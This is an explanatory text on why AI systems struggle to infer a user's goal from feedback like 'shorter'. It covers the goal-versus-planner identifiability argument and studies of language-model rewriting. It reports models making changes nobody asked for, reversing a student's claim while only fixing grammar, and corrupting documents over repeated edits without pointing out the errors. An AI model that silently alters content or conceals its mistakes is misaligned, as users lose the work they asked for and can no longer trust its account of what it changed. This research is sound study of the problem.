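They describe a person by an objective $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the objective into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour $\pi = p(R)$. Any objective can fit any behaviour, because the planner could ignore the objective and always produce $\pi$. For example, at least three accounts fit everything Ben says about length.

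| Ben's goal | How he chooses his requests |
|---|---|
| 800 words | He asks for what he wants. |
| As far from 800 words as possible | He always asks for the opposite of what he wants. |
| None | He says "shorter" above 800 words and "longer" below, out of habit. |

More drafts can't help, because all three accounts predict the same reply to every draft. The possible damage is also large. Using an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the system does, some objective consistent with the observed behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

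Choosing the simplest account doesn't single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the objective. Adding a few lines to any such program makes it produce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The account in which Ben has no goal is about that short, since it consists of his behaviour and an objective that is always zero. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds only two minus signs, so the account in which Ben wants the opposite is about as simple as the sensible one.

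They argue that the sensible account is probably longer than the one with no goal because it has to specify people's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine. This is a conjecture, which they support with informal arguments. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. But even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its reverse in any reasonable language.

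People often agree when they infer each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share "normative assumptions", which they didn't learn from observing behaviour. The 10% slip rate in the calculation about Ben is one such assumption. With a slip rate of 90%, the same ten requests would have favoured "longer is always better" by 3.5 billion to one. It is reasonable to assume that people ask for what they want more than half the time, but the system can't check this by collecting more requests.

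Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume instead that people learn from experience, in the sense that their average regret eventually falls to zero. This rules out a Ben who never stops asking for the opposite of what he wants, but not a Ben with no goal, because he never has any regret.

An observer could also look at how the person reaches decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who decides to stay in a hand of poker against Bob. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confident manner, that his hand is better. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code to see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's behaviour. This works only if the observer knows what the parts of the program represent, and it is much harder to know this about the parts of a brain.

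These replies all rely on something besides behaviour, so they don't refute the argument. The argument has only modest practical consequences for a writing system, which can start from the fairly safe assumption that Ben usually asks for what he wants. That assumption is less safe if Ben misjudges the draft's length or exaggerates to bargain.

### What the remedies cost

**Richer candidate sets.** Adding targets between 0 and 2,000 words reduced the probability of the empty page from near certainty to 11%. But the system would still have sent Ben 400 words, because the choice among the remaining targets depended on the starting probabilities. If it had started out favouring targets near the current draft's length, it would have made a smaller cut, which would suit Ben but not someone who needs 200 words for a slide. More candidates also require more varied data and more computation. Bobu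 and colleagues point out that a large set also makes misspecification harder to detect, because some wrong candidate will usually fit the replies so far.

The system could trust its predictions less the further a draft is from those Ben has seen. Suppose $g$ is the slope in the requested direction and $K$ is the most that slope can change per hundred words. A cut of $s$ hundred words then gains at least $gs - \frac{1}{2}Ks^2$, which is largest at $s = g/K$. For Ben at 1,000 words, $g$ is 4 and the correct $K$ is 2, so the system cuts 200 words and reaches his ideal. It would cut 800 words, leaving 200, if it set $K$ at 0.5, and cut 50 if it set $K$ at 8.

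The system cannot infer $g$ or $K$ from requests for "shorter", so it has to get both from elsewhere, for instance from other users. A cautious system also needs more rounds when the user wants a drastic change. The formula does not protect against a sudden drop in value, such as when a funder rejects every report under 900 words.

The system can make small, reversible cuts without knowing Ben's target. If it cuts 50 words at a time and Ben reads every draft, he reaches 800 words after four cuts. If it cuts too much, it can restore the previous version. The drawback is that this takes Ben's time, and someone who wanted 200 words would need 16 rounds.

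Small steps can still end at a version that is better than any similar one but not the best, as with the client who likes both a full report and a short summary but nothing in between. They can also cycle through the same versions if no single objective fits all the user's requests. The method depends on the user noticing each change and on the system being able to undo it, which it can't do once someone has sent the report to the funder.

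Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person should stop and ask for clarification when $\beta$ is below a threshold for every candidate. For a robot that receives only occasional corrections, they suggest ignoring the ones it can't explain. This avoids interruptions, but if the person is right, the robot will carry on doing the wrong thing.

The robot can also say what it is unsure about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations. If someone always keeps a cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the cup. The robot names the feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account.

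In a study with 12 people, naming the feature improved the learned objective by 0.021 on a normalised scale. Asking for more demonstrations without guidance made it worse by 0.018, and showing people what the robot had learned so far made it worse by 0.016. The robot also gave the named feature extra weight when learning from the new demonstrations, so the question may not account for the whole difference. The experimenters made sure the robot always named the right feature, and they told participants all four goals in advance. The study therefore tests whether such questions help, but not whether a robot could work out when to ask them or discover a goal that wasn't on its list.

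A system that asks only when it is uncertain would not have asked Ben anything, because its odds were 3.5 billion to one. Van Roy recalls King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and suggests that the genie should have asked about food before doing much damage. Similarly, a writing system could ask before sending anything much shorter than the drafts Ben has seen. It would ask some unnecessary questions and still miss damage in drafts of familiar length.

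Suppose the system asks Ben whether a 450-word report should be shorter or longer, and he says "longer". If the system considers target lengths at every multiple of 100 words, his answer raises its best guess from 400 words to 600. But if it considers only the two original candidates, it treats his answer as a probable slip. The odds for "shorter is always better" fall to 387 million to one, so the system still gives Ben an empty page.

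## What language models do when asked to change a text

The system that sent Ben an empty page was hypothetical. Chang and colleagues tested how real language models carry out requests like his. The models usually made at least part of the requested change, but they also made changes nobody had asked for.

### Scoring a rewrite

The researchers took 64 texts, including news articles, Reddit posts and passages from novels, and drew 32 targets for each, which gave 2,048 requests. Each target changed three of four attributes (reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length) and left the fourth unchanged. They spread the targets evenly because people often ask for "more formal and longer" but rarely for "more formal but shorter", so a test built from real chats would include few requests of the second kind.

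Fixed formulas measured the attributes. Reading difficulty was the Flesch-Kincaid grade, an estimate of the American school grade a reader needs:

$$0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59.$$

The formality score rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections.

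A template turned each target into words, using "slightly" and "much" by the rule described at the start. The length scale ran from 78 to 1,509 words, so "shorter" on its own meant a cut of about 290 to 720 words. The models had no access to these numbers. To allow for this vagueness, the researchers grouped the results into the ranges the words stood for before calculating errors, but a model whose "slightly" covered a different range would still lose points.

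Let $x$ be the original text's position on the four scales, $x^*$ the target and $y$ the model's version. The requested change is $d = x^* - x$ and the actual change is $m = y - x$. The steering error is the distance $\|x^* - y\|$, and the researchers split it into two parts:

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{|d\cdot(x^*-y)|}{\|d\|^2}, \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\|m - \frac{m\cdot d}{\|d\|^2}\,d\|}{\|m\|}.$$

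Miscalibration measures how far the model undershot or overshot in the requested direction, as a share of the requested change. Orthogonality is the share of the actual change that was perpendicular to the requested direction.

Suppose reading difficulty and formality are the only dimensions, and a text starts at $(0.4, 0.4)$. The user asks for a text that is harder to read and has $(0.7, 0.4)$ in mind, a move from about grade 7 to grade 10. The model produces a text at $(0.6, 0.6)$. If we ignore the grouping, the steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.22$. Miscalibration is $0.1/0.3 \approx 0.33$, because the model made only two-thirds of the requested change. Orthogonality is $0.2/0.283 \approx 0.71$, because the text became more formal by as much as it became harder. Orthogonality is also the sine of the angle between the requested and actual changes, which is 45° here.

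### What the models changed

Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of Meta's Llama 3 models that the researchers tested, had a median steering error of 0.452. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.429. Picking a random level for every attribute would give 0.770.

Larger models were better at judging how much to change. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 0.455 with 70 billion. But size and newness hardly affected orthogonality. The best median was 0.718, for Llama 3.3 70B, which corresponds to an angle of about 46° from the requested direction, if the text moved that way at all.

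Sideways movement can occur without a side effect in the ordinary sense, when the model changes the requested attributes in the wrong proportions. If a user wants difficulty to rise by 0.6 and formality by 0.3, and the model raises both by 0.4, the orthogonality is 0.32 even though the model changed only the attributes the user asked it to change. Most requests in the test named three attributes, so some of the measured error must be of this kind.

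The clearest evidence of real side effects comes from requests that mentioned reading difficulty but not formality. When Llama 3.3 70B made a text harder in response to these requests, it tended to make the text more formal too. It also did worse when a request went against this tendency. The median steering error was 0.404 when the user wanted both attributes to move in the same direction, and 0.535 when the user wanted them to move in opposite directions, such as a harder but less formal text. The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models in the test showed the same pattern.

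These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced them, so the figures are poor evidence of how large the errors are now. A similar problem appears when researchers adjust a model's internal activity instead of asking it for a change. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) found that pushing a model towards one behaviour often changed others, though the researchers could largely predict which.

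### Attempts to reduce side effects

The standard prompt included an instruction, in capital letters, to leave everything else alone "even if it makes the rewritten text sound unnatural or otherwise awkward". Replacing that instruction with specific editing advice reduced the small Llama model's median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but no wording reduced orthogonality by much.

The researchers also had the small model write several versions and kept the one with the lowest steering error. With four attempts its median error was 0.404, lower than any model achieved in one attempt. Each further doubling, up to 128 attempts, lowered the error by at most 0.031. The model can therefore produce better rewrites than it usually does. But the researchers used the target numbers to choose the best version. A user who says "shorter" hasn't given those numbers, so they would have to read the versions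 and pick one.

The researchers changed the model itself through reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that score well. For this training, they used only reading difficulty and formality, and each request named one of them. The table gives the small Llama model's averages on new texts, grouped by what the training rewarded.

| Reward | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
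|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Low steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Low miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Low orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full steering error worked much better than picking the best of 128 attempts, which gave an average error of 0.210, but it didn't reduce side effects. The untrained model's orthogonality was low partly because it returned 13% of the texts unchanged, and an unchanged text has no side effects. The trained model stopped returning texts unchanged. When the reward covered only the requested attribute, the other attribute drifted much further, as we would expect when an optimiser's objective leaves something out.

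The trained model also scored about as well on orthogonality for requests for opposite changes as for matching ones, but mainly because it got worse at the matching ones. The average for matching changes worsened from 0.216 to 0.322, while the average for opposite changes improved only from 0.330 to 0.317.

The trained model showed better control in some individual rewrites. When asked to make a Reddit post more formal but easier to read, the untrained model used much longer words, which made the post harder to read. The trained model used somewhat longer words but cut the average sentence length from 22.5 words to 12.5.

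Another rewrite shows a weakness in the measurements. The trained model made a news story much more informal by adding phrases like "and stuff" and "you know?". Sentences grew from 23 words to 33, which raised the reading grade level by 3.9, while slightly shorter words lowered it by 1.2. By the formula, the informal version was almost three grades harder to read, though few readers would agree. When the researchers had a language model compare originals with rewrites, it agreed with the measurements about which was harder to read 73% of the time and about which was longer 84%.

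### When an extra change is a fault

The test measures whether a model can carry out a request, not whether it can work out what the user wants overall. But a model that makes a text more formal when asked only to make it harder to read acts as if it had inferred an unstated wish. Sometimes that would help. A job applicant who asks for more advanced vocabulary in a cover letter would probably also welcome a more formal tone, but a novelist who wants a teenager's monologue to be denser would not.

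Suppose that 70% of people who ask for a harder text want formality to rise by 0.2, and the rest want it unchanged. A model that can't tell these users apart and minimizes average squared error will raise formality by 0.14 for everyone, which is too little for most users and too much for the rest.

A model should drop a guess about what the user wants once the user contradicts it. In the test, the models made other changes even though the prompt ruled them out. They also did worse when the user explicitly asked for formality to change in the opposite direction. Perhaps informal but difficult prose is harder to write. But adding formality to such a text doesn't help the user, so at least some of these unrequested changes are faults.

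The harm from an unrequested change also depends on whether the user notices it. Most people would see that a report had doubled in length, but they could easily miss a change to its claims. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, with an expert's comments, and asked for several kinds of revision. Even when asked only to correct the grammar, the models shifted the essays' meaning significantly. The students' own revisions, made in response to the same comments, shifted it less and in more varied directions.

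One student wrote in an essay that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for them. When Claude Haiku corrected the grammar, it reversed the comparison to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but it kept the conclusion that America was not ready and removed the "perhaps".

The expert's comments could have encouraged the models to revise the arguments, so a plain request to fix the grammar might cause smaller shifts. The measure of meaning may also pick up some changes in style. The models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, were small and have since been replaced. Even with these limitations, the reversed comparison is clearly an error.

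### Many edits in a row

A user who asks for one small cut at a time relies on the model to preserve everything else in every round. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested this over long series of edits, using pairs of instructions that should cancel out. For example, a model would split an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense, then merge the files back together. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger, so any difference is an error.

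The researchers ran ten such pairs in a row on documents from 52 professional fields. The table shows how much of the content remained, on average, for the three best of 19 models.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |

The models mostly made few but severe errors, and they didn't point them out. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse, at 68.3%, when it was allowed to edit the files with software tools. Python code was an exception, and most of the models preserved it almost perfectly.

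These three models were among the strongest available in early 2026, though newer ones have since replaced them. The tasks also required the model to reorganise a whole document, which is harder than making it shorter. Each edit was a separate session, so the model couldn't look back at an earlier version.

Still, the results complicate the advice to make small, reversible changes, because each extra edit is another chance to damage a figure or a name. The system could reduce this risk by keeping the original text and applying all the requests so far to it in one edit, instead of editing the latest version.

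### Using directions to search

Researchers have also studied whether language models can use directional feedback to solve a problem over several attempts. Nie and colleagues, who contrasted "too hot" with "not quite right", ran their experiments in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long since replaced.

In the first experiment, a model had to find the lowest point of a hidden function of two numbers. It had ten attempts and saw the function's value after each. In some runs it also saw the gradient, in some it was told only which of the two numbers to change, and in some it got no further help. The researchers avoided functions with their lowest point at $(0, 0)$, because the models tended to guess that point first.

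One of the four functions was the Booth function,

$$(x_1 + 2x_2 - 7)^2 + (2x_1 + x_2 - 5)^2,$$

which is lowest at $(1, 3)$. At $(0, 0)$ it falls fastest in the direction $(34, 38)$, so the model should raise both numbers. But a step of a tenth of that vector leads to $(3.4, 3.8)$, which is too high on both. Even with the full gradient, the model has to choose how far to go.

Both models did better with the gradient, and their final answers were about as good as those of a standard gradient method. GPT-4 ended up slightly further from the lowest point than GPT-3.5, possibly because each model chose its own step sizes. Without outside feedback, a second call to the same model could suggest a direction based on the earlier attempts, which helped, but less than the real gradient did.

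In the second experiment, a model had to write poems with 7, 8, 9 or 10 syllables in every line. The feedback included the number of syllables in each line and whether to add or remove some. Another model used this feedback to revise the first model's instructions, and the system kept the new instructions only if they raised the average score. The instructions improved reliably.

In both experiments the system received a score after every attempt, and for the poems it also had the target. A request for "shorter" provides neither. The results show that these models could use a direction to reach a goal they could check, but not that they could infer an unstated goal.

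### Learning preferences from edits

Users also reveal what they want by editing a model's drafts. The earlier rules for learning from corrections adjusted numerical weights, but a language model can describe the preference in words. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces CIPHER, a method that does this. After each edit, GPT-4 writes a short description of the preference that would explain the change. When the next document arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier documents, merges their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt.

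If the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER in effect treats this as approval and keeps the description it has just used. Gao and colleagues added this rule because a model asked to explain the absence of edits would conclude that the user had no preferences.

In a 200-round test of CIPHER, GPT-4 also played the user, whose hidden preferences depended on the kind of document. For Wikipedia pages, for example, the user wanted brief summaries in bullet points. CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails compared with no learning. A method that learned a single preference from the early rounds and applied it to every summary led to more editing than no learning.

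Less editing didn't always mean a better understanding of the user. Of four versions of CIPHER that wrote emails, the one that needed the least editing identified the right preference in 36% of rounds, and the one that needed the most identified it in 49%. Guessing would be right in 25%. The amount of editing varied a lot between runs, so this ranking could be due to chance. But the result fits the earlier finding that a system can offer good options while having the wrong weights.

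Some of the same researchers later trained models directly on edits. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of learning from an edited draft. A model can imitate the edited draft, which makes sense if that draft is close to what the user wants, or it can learn only that the edited draft is better than the original, which is the weaker assumption behind coactive learning. The training data came from simulated users who edited either for all their preferences or, in each round, for only some of them. The table shows how much a user who edited for all their preferences had to change the summaries after training, relative to the summaries' length.

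| Training | Data from thorough users | Data from partial users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Imitate the edited draft | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Prefer the edited draft to the original | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Imitation helped a lot when users had fixed everything, but hardly at all when they had fixed only part. The weaker reading worked better than imitation on partial edits. When users had fixed everything, though, it did worse than no training, perhaps because it tended to make the model repeat itself. Combining the two worked best for summaries, but not always for emails.

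All these gains depend on simulated users behaving like people. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested simplified versions of such methods with both simulated users and people. When GPT-4o, which has since been replaced, acted as the user, drafts improved after one example and then stopped improving. With 30 people, showing the model earlier edits made no significant difference. Keeping a written list of preferences seemed to help, but Gröner and Chiou distrust that result because people in that group mostly deleted sentences. The study was small, excluded many participants and left out CIPHER's search for similar documents, so it doesn't show that CIPHER would fail with real users.

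One of its failures is especially relevant to requests to make a text shorter. From one person's edits, GPT-4o correctly inferred that "the user shortened the summary significantly", but it didn't record the length before or after, and later summaries got no shorter. The person had stopped cutting at a particular length, but the model's description included only the direction of the change.

Later systems try to get better evidence or check what they have inferred. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) presents a method that learns from texts users wrote themselves, which may avoid the problem that people settle for light edits when given a draft. *Designing with Cinematic Language* (2026) describes a video-editing assistant that looks for repeated evidence of a preference in a user's edits, then asks the user to confirm it before applying it to a new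 task. A writing assistant could do the same, but it would have to ask the user to confirm a specific length, not just a preference for shorter summaries.
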